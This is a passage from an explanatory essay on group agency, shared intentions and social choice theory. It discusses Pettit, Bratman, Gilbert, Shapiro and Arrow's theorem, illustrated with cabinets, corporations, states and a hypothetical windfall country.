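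Pettit prefers to have the group review such conflicts. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit, 2023) describes a straw-vote procedure in which a group votes on each question but treats the result as provisional. If a new vote conflicts with earlier ones, the members identify the votes that clash and discuss which to give up. The cabinet might question its engineers again and decide that the dam wouldn't work after all. It could also ask a committee to list the consistent positions and then choose among them itself. The four positions are to build the dam, or not to build it because the risk is slight, because the dam wouldn't work, or for both reasons.

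Discussion may change some ministers' minds. If it doesn't, every consistent position will overrule a majority on at least one question, because the majority views on the different questions conflict. Pettit accepts this and adds that a group whose members all refuse to give way may have to dissolve.

The cabinet could avoid this problem by letting the prime minister decide everything, but that would violate anonymity. It could also require a majority of more than two thirds, which ensures that the group never accepts clashing claims on three connected questions like these. If it did accept three clashing claims, fewer than a third of the members would have rejected each one, so at least one member would have accepted all three and contradicted herself. But in a cabinet of three, this threshold requires unanimity, and the ministers don't all agree on any of the questions. The cabinet would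 therefore have no view on the dam.

The dilemma doesn't arise if the members can be seated in a row so that, on every question, the yeses are all on one side and the noes on the other. A member exactly in the middle then agrees with the majority every time. Her views are consistent, so the group's are too. The three ministers can't be seated this way, because each of them disagrees with both of the others on one question, so none of them can sit in the middle.

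### Are group agents real?

Whichever procedure the cabinet uses to reach a consistent position, working out its views requires knowing how it resolves conflicts as well as how many ministers hold each opinion. In their book *Group Agency* (2011), List and Pettit conclude that such views belong to the group itself. *The Normative Standing of Group Agents* (2012), a commentary on the book, points out that they combine this realism with a fairly modest account of what groups are made of. On their account, explanations of what a group does shouldn't appeal to any force beyond the attitudes and behaviour of individuals, and a group's views can't change unless something about its members changes too.

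Surprising results don't make a procedure an agent, since a faulty calculator produces them too. Pettit therefore tests groups as he tests his kitchen robot, by asking what they would do if conditions changed. He imagines strangers on a beach who form a human chain to save a drowning child. They act together, but nothing about the group determines what it would have done if there had been a life raft, or if the child had been on a crumbling cliff. A lifeboat service, by contrast, has crews, standing orders and someone who decides when to launch, so we can often work out what it would have done in different conditions.

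Some philosophers still think that group agents are fictions. Pettit (2014), in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions*, divides their objection into three claims:

- Statements about a group's aims are only metaphors.
- They are a convenient way of talking about the aims of a particular person or set of people.
- They are dispensable, because we could explain the social world without them.

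"The lifeboat service wants to save the child" is more than a metaphor, because we can use the service's aim to predict that it will send a helicopter if its boat breaks down. We can't predict anything similar about the sea from "the sea wants to drown the child".

The claim that a group's aims really belong to particular people fits some groups well. Pettit admits that a group under a dictator might just be one powerful person with many helpers. The claim is harder to apply to the workers who voted on the safety device. If they follow the premise procedure, the company gives up the pay rise even though all three workers oppose doing so.

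The claim that group agents are dispensable is the most serious of the three. A patient observer could explain the workers' decision without mentioning a group mind, by listing their votes and noting that they had agreed to follow the procedure. But this explanation covers only these workers on this occasion, whereas someone who knows the company's policies could predict what it would do after all three workers had retired. Pettit's robot had a goal for a similar reason, since its behaviour followed a pattern that wouldn't be apparent from a list of its motor currents. The reply is convincing if useful patterns are enough to make something real, as Dennett thinks. Philosophers who want more than that still dispute the matter, and Moen (2023) asks again in *Groups as fictional agents* whether group agency is just a fiction.

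### Who sets up the procedure?

A new political party has to choose its voting rules before it can use them to decide anything. Townsend thinks this is a problem for Pettit's theory, because a group seems to need a mind already to give itself one.

Townsend begins with a television station that asks three viewers about replacing one of two programmes with Olympic diving. Two of the three want the diving, but two want to keep *Game of Thrones* and two want to keep *Mad Men*. These majority views conflict in the same way as the ministers' votes, but the viewers have no reason to worry, because they aren't trying to decide anything together. Townsend asks why a cabinet or a court should worry either, unless we already assume it is a single agent.

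Pettit replies that judges, unlike viewers, share a purpose. Each judge intends that they serve it together, intends to do her own part, and believes that the others intend the same. These are all intentions of individuals, so they don't presuppose a group agent. But the court serves the purpose less well if it contradicts itself, so each judge has a reason to prevent contradictions.

Townsend accepts that this may explain why the members want a consistent group, but he doubts that they could create one together, because someone who reasons on behalf of a group acts as part of its machinery rather than for herself. He compares her to a man who hopes to discover by accident that his partner is having an affair. The man can wish for this but can't intend it, since planning the discovery would stop it from being an accident.

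The comparison seems weak, because people can plan to follow rules whose results they don't yet know. For example, the founders of a party can agree that conference votes will stand until another conference reverses them, and each founder can intend to obey this rule even when she loses. Pettit's straw vote is no harder to explain, since people can hold a vote, notice a conflict and discuss it as individuals. Townsend suggests that recognition by outsiders may also help to create group agents. This is plausible for parties, whose voters and rivals expect them to stand by what they have said.

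Once a party has such rules, its declared aims have an unusual authority. Pettit points out that if the members have agreed to follow an authorised spokesperson's statements, those statements settle what the group thinks, whereas a pollster only reports what voters already think. A party that adopts a tax cut at its conference can later say that it has changed its mind, but not that it was mistaken about what it thought. If it has pledged to cut taxes whatever happens, it can't use a change of mind as an excuse either.

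### Volkswagen and its cleaners

In *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, Strudler (2023) disputes that large companies are clear cases of group agents, despite their boards, policies and spokespeople. His main example is the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which the company's engineers, directed by its managers, developed devices that made diesel cars appear less polluting during official tests. Strudler is willing to assume that groups can be agents, and that some of the managers and engineers may have formed one, but he denies that this agent was Volkswagen.

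He compares the company to a ship that three pirates have seized. The pirates enslave the crew, agree to sail south and turn the wheel while the crew scrub the deck. The three pirates may form a group agent, but the crew are not part of it. Most of Volkswagen's employees were in a similar position. They fitted windscreens, cleaned floors or served lunch, and the people running the scheme hid it from them.

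Strudler argues that if a company is just its managers, blaming Volkswagen adds nothing to blaming them. For "Volkswagen did it" to mean more than that, the agent has to include ordinary employees, and something has to connect them to the decision. Pettit once suggested that employees commit themselves to standing behind the company's spokespeople. But an electrician who takes a job at a car factory agrees to do wiring, which doesn't commit her to the firm's choice of tyres, let alone to a fraud.

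Strudler thinks most corporate scandals are like this. In the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 people and spilled oil into the Gulf of Mexico, most employees of the oil company BP could have known nothing about the drilling procedures at fault. He also rejects the idea that employees belong to the agent because they follow the company's rules, because an arborist might trim Volkswagen's trees under the same instructions as an employee one year and as an outside contractor the next.

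Pettit now requires members only to acquiesce, not to commit. Members acquiesce if they knowingly play their part and accept that others will play theirs, even if they do so unwillingly, perhaps because the only alternative is starvation. Volkswagen's cleaners seem to meet this condition, but so does Gustav the contractor, and perhaps the enslaved crew do too. The condition therefore doesn't draw the boundary that Strudler wants. It isn't obvious that a sharp boundary is needed, since nobody can say exactly when food becomes part of the person eating it.

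Strudler's point about redundancy is strongest when someone inside the company chose the wrongful act, as at Volkswagen, and weaker when the company's procedures produced an outcome nobody chose, as with the safety device. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Are corporations moral agents* (2015) discusses a company whose commitment to beating its competitors always outweighs its legal and environmental duties. It suggests that we might be justified in forcing such a company to consider environmental effects explicitly in its decisions. Replacing the managers might change very little if their successors had to follow the same rule. That rule is also a crude ranking of aims, so such a company comes closer to having an objective than most groups do.

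### States as group agents

Pettit counts states as group agents, but not bond markets or generations. A generation has no procedure for reaching decisions, whereas a state has parliaments, courts and ministries that issue orders in its name. In *The State*, Pettit (2023) argues that a state's function is to maintain a system of law under which citizens know where they stand with one another and with their rulers. To do this well, it has to act as a group agent. Its courts and legislature must not give people contradictory instructions, and its police and soldiers must not pursue their own policies. The Irish Times' *The State by Philip Pettit* (2023) quotes his demand for "a single voice" that officials can support.

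Pettit also wants power to be divided, so that officials can't easily use it for themselves. This seems to conflict with the group speaking with a single voice. Hobbes thought that a divided government would produce rival sovereigns and civil war, and the philosopher Tongdong Bai has raised a similar objection to Pettit's view. Bai draws on the scholar Lü Simian, who argued that where checks and balances seem to settle matters, one institution must secretly make the final decision.

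Pettit replies by describing a state made up of two committees. One proposes laws and the other decides whether to enact them. Neither can make a law alone, so neither has the last word, but together they produce a single body of law. Pettit argues that the sovereign is the whole arrangement. He compares someone who looks for the sovereign among the committees to a visitor who has seen all the Oxford colleges and then asks to see the university.

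The reply shows that a divided state can be one agent, but it doesn't guarantee that a particular state is. The two committees might reject each other's plans for years, or the army might ignore the government. Pettit is describing how a state should work to perform its function, and some actual states don't work that way. He also separates this function from justice. He thinks England under King John performed it to some extent, because Magna Carta gave the barons some security against the king and one another, but was still far from just. A state can therefore be an agent while serving only a small part of its society.

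Hobbes offers a simpler alternative in his artificial person, a state that acts only through its representatives. Townsend writes that List and Pettit consider such agency redundant, because we could describe everything the state does by talking about individuals. In *Leviathan on a Leash* (2020), the political theorist Sean Fleming defends a version of Hobbes's account in which the state is a character that officials represent, rather than an actor. A child can sell a house through a guardian without understanding the contract, and a state can likewise borrow money or break a treaty through its officials without having a mind.

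Fleming's account explains public debt at least as well as Pettit's, since a state can owe 50 billion on either view. Pettit objects to Hobbes that authorising a representative isn't enough when the representative is an assembly. If the assembly follows the majority on every question, it may both demand and forbid the same dam. It needs a way to deal with such conflicts, which gives it views that don't simply reflect those of its members. Fleming could accept this and say that the assembly is an agent but the state isn't. But in the state with two committees, the agent would have to be both committees and the rules connecting them, which is very close to what Pettit means by the state.

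Even a well-organised state may lack an objective in the strict sense. A cabinet that resolves its conflict over the dam has consistent views about one project, but may never have decided how much flood protection to give up for better schools. If parliament in the windfall country voted to spend the 10 billion on pensions, the state would have made a decision, but we couldn't infer from that decision how the state ranked schools against the reserve fund.

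### What a whole society would need

Pettit distinguishes three meanings of "the people". The first is the separate residents of a territory, who aren't organised to do anything together. The second is the people organised as a state, which is a group agent. The third is citizens who keep a legal system going by obeying its laws and filling its offices because they expect others to do the same. Pettit thinks Americans acted together in the third sense in 1787, when they replaced the Articles of Confederation with a new constitution in a way the Articles didn't allow. But he doesn't count them as a group agent in that sense, because they had no organised way of pursuing a purpose across different situations.

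For a whole society, with its firms, churches and families, to qualify as an agent under Pettit's conditions, it would need at least the following:

- A decision-making body whose statements of the society's aims everyone accepted as authoritative, including in matters such as what firms should produce and what churches should teach.
- A record of past decisions, and some court or committee that could send conflicting ones back for review.
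- Offices that could turn the decisions into tasks for particular firms, congregations and households.
- Members who knowingly played their part, even if they did so reluctantly.

A commune of fifty people might have all of these if it held a weekly meeting to decide on work, money and schooling. Most countries have them only for the work of the state. A ministry can tell a tax inspector what to do in the state's name, but a grocer who opens a second shop isn't carrying out anyone's decision about the society's aims. A court can strike down a law that conflicts with the constitution, but no court checks whether what churches teach about thrift fits with what banks advertise. A government could try to fill these gaps by taking control of every firm, church and family. If it succeeded, the society might become a group agent, but only because almost nothing in it would remain outside the state.

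Without such organs, conflicts in public opinion don't show that a society is irrational. Suppose most people polled want lower taxes, most want better hospitals and most oppose borrowing, but the hospitals would cost more than the current budget allows. Much as with Townsend's television viewers, each majority may be made up of different people, each with consistent views. The conflict becomes a practical problem only for the government, which has to write a budget.

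## Shared intentions and how far they scale

The strangers who form a human chain to reach a drowning child are saving the child together, but Pettit doesn't count them as a group agent because they have no voting rules or spokesperson. Philosophers say such people have a shared intention, meaning that they jointly intend to do something together. A society that isn't a group agent might share aims in the same way. But nearly all the standard examples involve two people, such as two people on a walk, and it isn't obvious that a theory based on them also applies to a society of two hundred million.

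### Two friends and a stranger

In *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, the philosopher Michael Bratman (2008) imagines two friends walking down Fifth Avenue while a stranger walks alongside them. All three keep roughly the same pace and nobody bumps into anyone. Only the friends are walking together, although someone filming from across the street might see no difference.

The difference lies in what the stranger intends, not in what he knows. He may know where the friends are heading, adjust his speed to theirs, and realise that they are doing the same. Bratman adds that he may even want to delay them, and refrain only because he won't use force. He then expects all three to reach the corner but doesn't intend it. Someone who intends an outcome looks for ways to bring it about and rules out whatever would prevent it. If one friend sprained an ankle, the other would normally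 stop to help, while the stranger might be delighted.

People can all hold the same view, and even know that they do, without holding it as a group. *Collective Intentionality*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert. A company's dress code committee and telephone committee happen to have the same members, who all think spandex is unsuitable for the office and know that the others think so too. The dress code committee may well have a view on spandex, but the telephone committee needn't have one. Likewise, every citizen might want better schools, and know that everyone else does, without the citizens having a shared intention to improve them.

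### Searle's "we intend"

John Searle, another American philosopher, compared two scenes in a park. In one, it starts to rain and the picnickers all run to the same shelter. In the other, dancers make the same movements as part of a performance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency*, Searle located the difference in the dancers' minds. Each dancer has an intention of the form "we are performing this piece" and derives from it the intention to run to the shelter, while each picnicker intends only to run there.

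Searle held that no combination of "I intend" and beliefs about other people adds up to "we intend". He imagined a business school class whose members all believe that selfishness benefits everyone through Adam Smith's invisible hand. Each graduate sets out to get rich, intends by doing so to play his part in helping humanity, and believes the others will do the same, yet they aren't cooperating. Requiring each of them to intend his part in a cooperative effort would assume the idea that needs explaining.

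This doesn't commit Searle to a group mind, because he puts the whole intention in each individual's head. He accepts that someone could have it alone. Suppose I push your stalled car, believing that you are pushing too, but you are only stretching your calves before a run. On his view, I still have the intention "we are pushing the car".

Searle's original account required each participant to have an intention in the "we" form, an intention derived from it to do his own part, and a sense of other people as possible partners. Chant, Hindriks and Preyer report in *Beyond the Big Four and the Big Five* that by 2010 he also required beliefs about what the others intend to contribute. Even then he left much unsaid about how the participants' intentions must fit together. If you intend that we go to the beach this afternoon and I intend that we work in the library, we each have an intention in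 the "we" form but share no plan. Two nationalists could be in the same position if both thought "we are restoring our country" but only one of them meant restoring the monarchy.

### Bratman's interlocking intentions

Bratman tries to build shared intentions out of ordinary ones. A person's intentions help her to coordinate what she does on Monday with what she does on Friday. Shared intentions do similar work between people, who use them to coordinate their actions and plans and to limit what they bargain about. He therefore looks for a set of individual attitudes that would do this work. Where J is any joint activity, such as going to New York, two people intend to J if they meet these conditions:

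1. Each intends that they J.
2. Each intends that they J in accordance with and because of both people's intentions in condition 1, and through subplans that mesh.
3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

The first condition alone would allow what Bratman calls a mafia case, in which each man intends that the two of them go for a walk and plans to achieve it by twisting the other's arm. The second rules this out by requiring each to intend that the other's own intention play a part, which is what Bratman means by interlocking. It also rules out trickery. If you intend to drive to New York and I plan to trick you into taking the train, I don't intend that our subplans mesh. Subplans mesh when people can carry them all out together, even if the subplans differ. Common knowledge means, roughly, that each knows about the intentions, knows that the other knows, and so on.

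For the trip itself to be a shared activity, the two must also respond to each other along the way. Normally each will be at least slightly disposed to help the other, but Bratman doesn't require them to owe each other anything.

The philosopher David Velleman raised a problem with the first condition. Forming an intention settles a question, so if I intend that we walk, you seem to have nothing left to decide. Bratman replies that I can intend that we walk if I can predict that you will intend it too, partly because I do, and you can predict the same about me. Each intention then persists only as long as the other does. This reply is plausible for two friends, but it requires them to know a good deal about each other.

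### Gilbert's joint commitment

Gilbert's best-known example is a walk that Jack and Sue take together. If Jack goes so fast that Sue can't keep up, Sue, unlike a passing stranger, is entitled to rebuke him. Gilbert infers that people who do something together have obligations to one another, which Bratman's conditions don't guarantee.

*Shared intention and personal intentions* (Gilbert 2009) argues that people share an intention if and only if they are jointly committed to intend something as a body. People make a joint commitment together, and none of them can cancel it alone. Gilbert treats it as a basic notion rather than a bundle of personal commitments. It forms when each person openly expresses readiness to be jointly committed with the others and this is common knowledge among them, even if they make no agreement. In one of her examples, Isobel tells Jake and Kirsten to go to London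 together. Jake and Kirsten exchange glances of pleasure and start on the details of the trip, and from then on they share an intention to go.

Each participant must have expressed readiness to join the plan. After that, each owes it to the others to do his part and needs their agreement to change or drop the plan. But he need not keep a matching intention of his own.

Bratman thinks obligations usually accompany shared activities but aren't essential to them. He imagines two fans of the novelist Ayn Rand who sing together after telling each other "no obligations". Other activities seem too wicked to create obligations. If two people are engaged in ethnic cleansing and one stops, the other can't claim that his partner was obliged to go on. Gilbert answers that the obligations she has in mind aren't moral ones, and that they hold even between pillagers, or when some participants have coerced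 others into joining. This makes her account consistent, but we can then infer little from a joint commitment about what anyone morally ought to do.

### Thin aims and stubborn aims

Bratman doesn't require participants to have the same reasons. You may want to paint the house because the paint is chipping, while I want to because I am sick of the colour. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions legislators from rival parties who pass a law together although each finds the other's motives unacceptable. There are probably limits, since someone who joins in mainly to gain control over his partner may not be sharing an activity.

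The shared plan can also be incomplete. Suppose that an older citizen, a parent and a saver in the windfall country decide to campaign together for the state to spend the 10 billion on security, but leave open whether that means pensions, schools or the reserve fund. On Bratman's account, they can share this intention if each is willing to adjust her plans to fit the others'. If each will campaign only for her own bloc's first choice, they share no intention, because they agree only on the word "security". Even if they are willing to bargain, their shared intention specifies little. We could report it accurately without knowing how much of one good they would give up for another.

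On Gilbert's account, the danger is instead that a stated aim may no longer have its members' support. Suppose six neighbours jointly commit to turning a derelict plot into a garden. After a wet spring all six privately lose interest, but nobody says so. They are still jointly committed to the garden. A pollster might find that none of them wants the garden, but that would not show that the group has given up its aim.

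Many philosophers find this too strong. Abraham Roth has suggested that each participant might have the authority to revise a shared intention when circumstances change, and that the others would have to go along unless they thought she had made a mistake. On this weaker view, one neighbour could end the garden project by pointing out that the soil was contaminated, but not just by losing enthusiasm. The aim would be easier to drop, but it would still be more than a summary of what the members currently want.

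### From a duet to Microsoft

Bratman limits his theory to what he calls modest sociality: small groups in which nobody has authority over anyone else. It covers a duet or two people going to New York together, but not an orchestra with a conductor or a school trip. He thinks the theory may help us understand law and democracy, but leaves that for other work.

The legal philosopher Scott Shapiro (2011), in *Massively Shared Agency*, asks what happens without these restrictions. He thinks authority is the easier problem. Friends might appoint a captain before sailing from New York to Nova Scotia because they couldn't coordinate in storms on their last voyage. They all still intend to sail there together, but the captain can also make their plans mesh by giving orders, which the crew intend to adopt as their own subplans. Bratman's theory needs only small changes to allow for this.

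Large projects are harder to explain by shared intentions, because they nearly always include people who don't care whether the project succeeds. In Shapiro's example, Abel offers Baker and Charlie $1,000 each to do as he says. He tells Baker to scrape the old paint off his house and Charlie to apply the new coat. Halfway through, Charlie says he is quitting. Baker replies that it doesn't matter to him, since he will get his money anyway. If Baker had intended that they paint the house, he would have picked up a brush, told Abel or argued with Charlie. Yet if Charlie changes his mind and finishes the job, it seems right to say that the two of them intentionally painted the house together.

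Large numbers also undermine Bratman's reply to Velleman. Most people at Microsoft have never heard of most of their colleagues. An employee can't make her intention depend on the intentions of colleagues she doesn't know exist, so she can't settle what the whole company will do, even in the indirect way that two friends can settle whether to go for a walk.

Bratman could accept these cases, because in his 2008 paper he is looking only for sufficient conditions and allows that shared intentions may take other forms. So the examples show that his theory is incomplete rather than false. Shapiro extends it to these cases using shared plans. A large group shares a plan to J if someone designed it so that members could J by following it, and most of them accept it. Accepting a plan means being committed to doing one's own part and letting others do theirs. Members needn't know the whole plan,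 but they must be able to find out the parts that concern them. They act together if they follow their parts, J happens as a result, they settle their conflicts peacefully and openly, and all of this is common knowledge. Shapiro deliberately leaves "most" vague, and he doesn't count people who reject the plan among those acting together.

People can also use plans to create offices, by committing in advance to follow whoever wins an election. They then don't have to choose a new source of authority from scratch each time an official leaves. This makes Shapiro's theory much better suited to countries than Bratman's.

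But a shared plan may reveal very little about anybody's aims. Shapiro describes a parent who asks two children to pick up their toys but doesn't expect them to do it. Each child does it to please the parent and hopes the other won't. The children have cleaned the room together, though neither intended that they would, and the parent only hoped for it. If a country's people can act together in this way, the fact that they built railways doesn't show that they shared a wish for them.

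### Can a whole population be jointly committed?

Gilbert thinks large groups can share intentions. The parties needn't pick one another out as individuals, she says, because they can be committed as people with some common feature, such as living on a particular island. She defines societies by joint commitments to social rules, according to a review of her 2006 book *A Theory of Political Obligation* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Each such rule requires members of the population to perform a certain action in certain circumstances.

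One objection to Gilbert's theory is that most residents were born in their country and never expressed readiness to commit to anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that Gilbert herself has worried about whether requiring such an expression limits what her theory can say about political obligation. She replies that people can express readiness through actions as well as words. One action may be enough, or it may take a series of actions over time, against a background that makes their meaning clear.

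The reply works well for a woman who votes, serves on juries and complains that a minister has broken "our" constitution, but badly for a neighbour who pays his taxes only because he fears prison. He behaves much like a willing taxpayer, and unless others can tell the two apart, it can't be common knowledge which of them is ready to commit. Gilbert holds that coercion doesn't prevent a joint commitment, but this helps only if the man has expressed readiness to commit. Gilbert may be right about a large part of a population without being right about all the residents.

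Even if everyone in a society were jointly committed to something, it might not be an aim. The people of an island could be jointly committed to driving on the left and obeying their parliament without having a joint view about the purpose of either.

### A student, a conscript and a losing voter

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example from the space race between the United States and the Soviet Union. The United States increases funding for physics to win the race. A graduate student uses some of the money to study rockets and satellites, and he teaches physics and engineering to undergraduates. He would never have entered the field without the funding, but he wants a career, a family and a mortgage he can pay, and he doesn't care about the space race.

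On Searle's account, the researcher doesn't share an intention to reach the Moon, since he never thinks "we are going there". He also fails Bratman's conditions, because he would carry on, as Baker did, if the programme collapsed and his grant continued. On Gilbert's account, he must have committed himself along with other Americans, and taking the grant doesn't seem enough to show that. On Shapiro's account, it depends on what he knows. If he understands that his research is part of a plan for reaching the Moon, and he leaves others to do their parts, he is participating in the project as much as a colleague who has dreamed of space since childhood. If he thinks the money is simply for physics, he is helping to cause the landing without taking part in it, like a farmer who grows the engineers' food.

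"America wanted to reach the Moon" may therefore have been true of the state, whose officials set the goal and paid for it, and of the many people who embraced it. Counting everyone whose work contributed is a poor way to estimate how many people embraced the goal.

Wars seem to offer better evidence of a shared aim, but people who feel the same enthusiasm for a war can want different things from it. The German philosopher Max Scheler thought that people who share an attitude can be in literally the same state of mind, as two parents may be at their child's deathbed. According to *Collective Intentionality*, one of his main examples was the national enthusiasm at the outbreak of the First World War, which he described with approval. But we can learn little from a cheering crowd about the people who stayed at home. Even within the crowd, one man may want to defend the border while another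 wants to gain a new province.

A conscript who obeys only to avoid punishment needn't intend that his country win, so he needn't share that intention on Searle's or Bratman's account. Shapiro mentions conscript armies as a reason for wanting a wider theory. On his theory, a conscript who follows orders and lets others follow theirs is fighting the war together with the volunteers, provided that they resolve their conflicts peacefully. It is less clear that an army which shoots deserters does this. On Gilbert's account, a conscript who expressed readiness to fight because he was threatened might even owe it to his comrades to do so. The American philosopher Wilfrid Sellars thought a group could have an intention that some members didn't share, but that the less a member shared of the group's intentions and beliefs, the harder it became to regard him as "one of us".

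In a referendum, people openly want different things. Suppose that in the town voting on a swimming pool, 6,000 people vote for it and 4,000 against. The losers don't intend that the town build the pool. They may intend that the town settle the question by a vote, but with a majority of 2,000, no single voter changed the result. Bratman's interdependence is therefore missing even for the decision to hold the vote and respect it.

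Gilbert could say that by voting, people express their readiness to accept the result. The town would then be committed to the pool, and the losers couldn't withdraw alone. If 2,000 supporters changed their minds a year later, so that 6,000 voters opposed the pool, the town would still be committed to it until the voters reversed the decision together, perhaps in a second referendum. Residents who didn't vote are harder to include. On Shapiro's account, the losers accept the plan if they pay the pool tax and let the builders work. On either account, the losers mainly share a way of deciding with the winners, and they can do so even if they believe the pool is a waste of money.

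### What strangers can share

Shared intentions can take several forms, and Butterfill (2025) argues that each main way of explaining them fits some cases that the others get wrong. If so, what the nine million citizens of the windfall country can share depends on which form we mean.

Searle's conditions are the easiest to meet on a large scale. Collingwood had already pointed out that people in a common enterprise need to know that they have partners, but not who the partners are. All nine million could think "we are providing for every generation", believe that the others thought the same, and each contribute. But they might have quite different ideas of what providing for a generation involves.

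Bratman's conditions would rarely, if ever, hold for all nine million people in the country. They could hold for a family saving for a child's education, friends running a parents' campaign, or ministers drafting a budget as equals. The country would contain many shared intentions, but we couldn't combine them into one that everyone shared.

On Gilbert's account, the citizens could be jointly committed to obeying the law, and in principle to an aim such as security in old age. To be committed to the aim, they would need to have expressed readiness to pursue it as a body, and many have probably done no more than vote for a party that mentioned it. *Implicit Coordination* (Martens and Roelofs, 2019) suggests that large numbers of people can also work towards a goal through intentions they are partly unaware of. If so, asking citizens about their aims might not reveal what they share, and anyone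 who claimed to have found a shared aim would have to infer it from the citizens' conduct.

On Shapiro's account, the citizens can share the budget itself as a plan. If parliament spends the 10 billion on pensions, most parents and savers will probably pay their taxes and let the pension office send out the money. They will have taken part in raising pensions, though the parents will still want the money to go to schools.

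## Building one objective from many preferences

The citizens of the windfall country may have no shared intention for the 10 billion, but each of them ranks the three uses. The finance minister could look for a rule that combines the nine million rankings into one, and use the result as the country's aggregate objective. Majority voting is the obvious rule to try first.

### A majority for everything

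If the minister holds a separate vote on each pair of uses, she gets these results:

| Question | Votes for the first | Votes for the second | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pensions or schools? | 6 million (older citizens, savers) | 3 million (parents) | Pensions |
| Schools or reserve fund? | 6 million (older citizens, parents) | 3 million (savers) | Schools |
| Reserve fund or pensions? | 6 million (parents, savers) | 3 million (older citizens) | Reserve fund |

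Pensions beat schools, schools beat the reserve fund, and the reserve fund beats pensions. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. Whichever use the minister funds, six million citizens would have preferred the same alternative. As in the discursive dilemma, each majority is a different group of people.

Parliament could still force a result by putting two uses to a vote and matching the winner against the third:

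- If it starts with pensions against schools, pensions win and then lose to the reserve fund.
- If it starts with schools against the reserve fund, schools win and then lose to pensions.
- If it starts with the reserve fund against pensions, the fund wins and then loses to schools.

The use left out of the first vote always wins, so whoever sets the order of the votes can choose the outcome. Voters can change that outcome by thinking ahead. If the older citizens foresee that pensions will lose to the fund, they can vote for schools in the first round and get their second choice instead of their last. But if everyone reasons this way, each order still produces a different winner.

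### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps a better rule would avoid the problem. Condorcet and his contemporaries looked for one by studying voting methods individually. Kenneth Arrow instead listed properties that a good rule should have and asked which rules have them all. In the form given in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), his conditions are:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every combination of rankings that the citizens might have.
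- Social ordering: the result is always a ranking of all the options, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- Weak Pareto: if every citizen ranks one option above another, so does the society's ranking.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no citizen whose preferences the society's ranking follows whatever everyone else thinks.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the society's ranking of two options depends only on how the citizens rank those two. If people changed their minds about the reserve fund but not about pensions against schools, the society's ranking of pensions against schools would stay the same.

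Arrow proved that with three or more options, no rule meets all five conditions.

The windfall country's rankings can be used to show why. Call a group decisive if the society's ranking puts one option above another whenever all the group's members do. By weak Pareto, the citizens as a whole are decisive. Now suppose that the older citizens and the savers are decisive together. Both prefer pensions to schools, so pensions must rank above schools. The reserve fund also needs a place in the ranking:

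- If it ranks below pensions, the older citizens have prevailed alone, since the parents and the savers both prefer the fund to pensions.
- If it ranks level with pensions or higher, it must rank above schools. The savers have then prevailed alone, since the other two blocs prefer schools to the fund.

Either way, one bloc has beaten the other six million citizens on one pair of options. Independence implies that the bloc would win on that pair whenever the citizens divided the same way.

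The bloc's power then extends to other pairs. Suppose the older citizens can get pensions ranked above the fund against everyone else's wishes. Suppose also that they rank pensions first, the fund second and schools third, while all other citizens put the fund first. Pensions rank above the fund because the older citizens prevail, and the fund ranks above schools because everyone agrees on that. So pensions must rank above schools, although we have assumed nothing about how the other citizens compare those two. By independence, the older citizens' preference for pensions over schools is enough to decide that ranking. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs, so the older citizens are decisive on their own.

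We can then split the older citizens into two groups and repeat the argument. Starting from nine million people, it takes at most 24 halvings to reach a decisive group of one person, who is a dictator.

Majority voting has no dictator, but it can produce the cycles that Condorcet discovered. According to *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026), every rule that meets the weak Pareto, independence and non-dictatorship conditions produces a cycle for some combination of rankings.

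Arrow proved that no rule can always produce a consistent ranking from individual rankings alone while meeting his other conditions. His theorem doesn't imply that the citizens of any actual country disagree in a way that makes majority voting produce an inconsistent ranking. If two of the three blocs had the same ranking, majority voting would reproduce it. Parliament could also still make a decision without a consistent ranking, for example by tossing a coin.

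The economist Ian Little objected in 1952 that a society needs a ranking only for the preferences its members actually have. If their tastes changed, there would be "a new world and a new order", and he saw no reason for the new order to resemble the old one. Independence would then serve no purpose, since it compares the rule's results under different sets of preferences. This objection does avoid the theorem. But if the minister has no rule for what she would do if the citizens wanted something else, she would find it hard to claim that she is acting because of what they want.

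Another response is to ask for slightly less than a full ranking. "Better than" must still be consistent, but "equally good" need not be, so A could tie with B and B with C while A ranked above C. The philosopher Allan Gibbard showed that every rule this allows creates an oligarchy, a group whose members get their way when they all agree and can each block any result they oppose.

### Getting more out of a ballot

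The independence condition has the weakest defence. The political theorist Gerry Mackie argues that "irrelevant" is a misleading word for the alternatives it excludes. In the American presidential election of 2000, a comparison of Al Gore with George W. Bush could reasonably leave out what voters thought of Abraham Lincoln. But the condition also excludes what they thought of Ralph Nader, who was on the ballot.

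The Borda count, named after the French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda, uses this extra information. With three options, each voter gives three points to her first choice, two to her second and one to her third. The count never produces a cycle, because it ranks options by their total points. In the windfall country, however, all three uses tie at 18 million points.

The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. Suppose the town that voted 6,000 to 4,000 for a swimming pool had also considered a library and a car park. The majority ranks the pool first, the library second and the car park third. The minority ranks the library first, the pool second and the car park third. The pool gets 26,000 points and the library 24,000. If the minority pretends to prefer the car park to the pool, the pool drops to 22,000 and the library wins, although nobody has changed which of those two they rank higher.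 Borda reportedly replied that he meant his method for honest people. Medieval advocates of the same method recommended that voters first swear to tell the truth and rid themselves of their sins.

Voters could also grade each option, for example as good, acceptable or bad, and the society could rank the options by their middle grade. Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki showed in 2007 that grading can satisfy versions of all Arrow's conditions, and Arrow himself said in 2012 that his theorem hadn't covered this possibility. But the method works only if people mean roughly the same thing by "good". If one citizen calls a tolerable use good and another calls only a perfect use good, their grades carry no more information than their rankings, and a result similar to Arrow's applies.

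### When disagreement runs along a line

Some patterns of disagreement can't produce a cycle. In *Public Choice*, a short history of the field he helped to found, the American economist James Buchanan gives the example of high, medium or low spending on education. Someone might prefer high spending to medium and medium to low. Someone else might want medium spending most and high spending least. But it would be rather odd to want low spending most, high spending next and medium spending least, and a cycle needs some voters like that.

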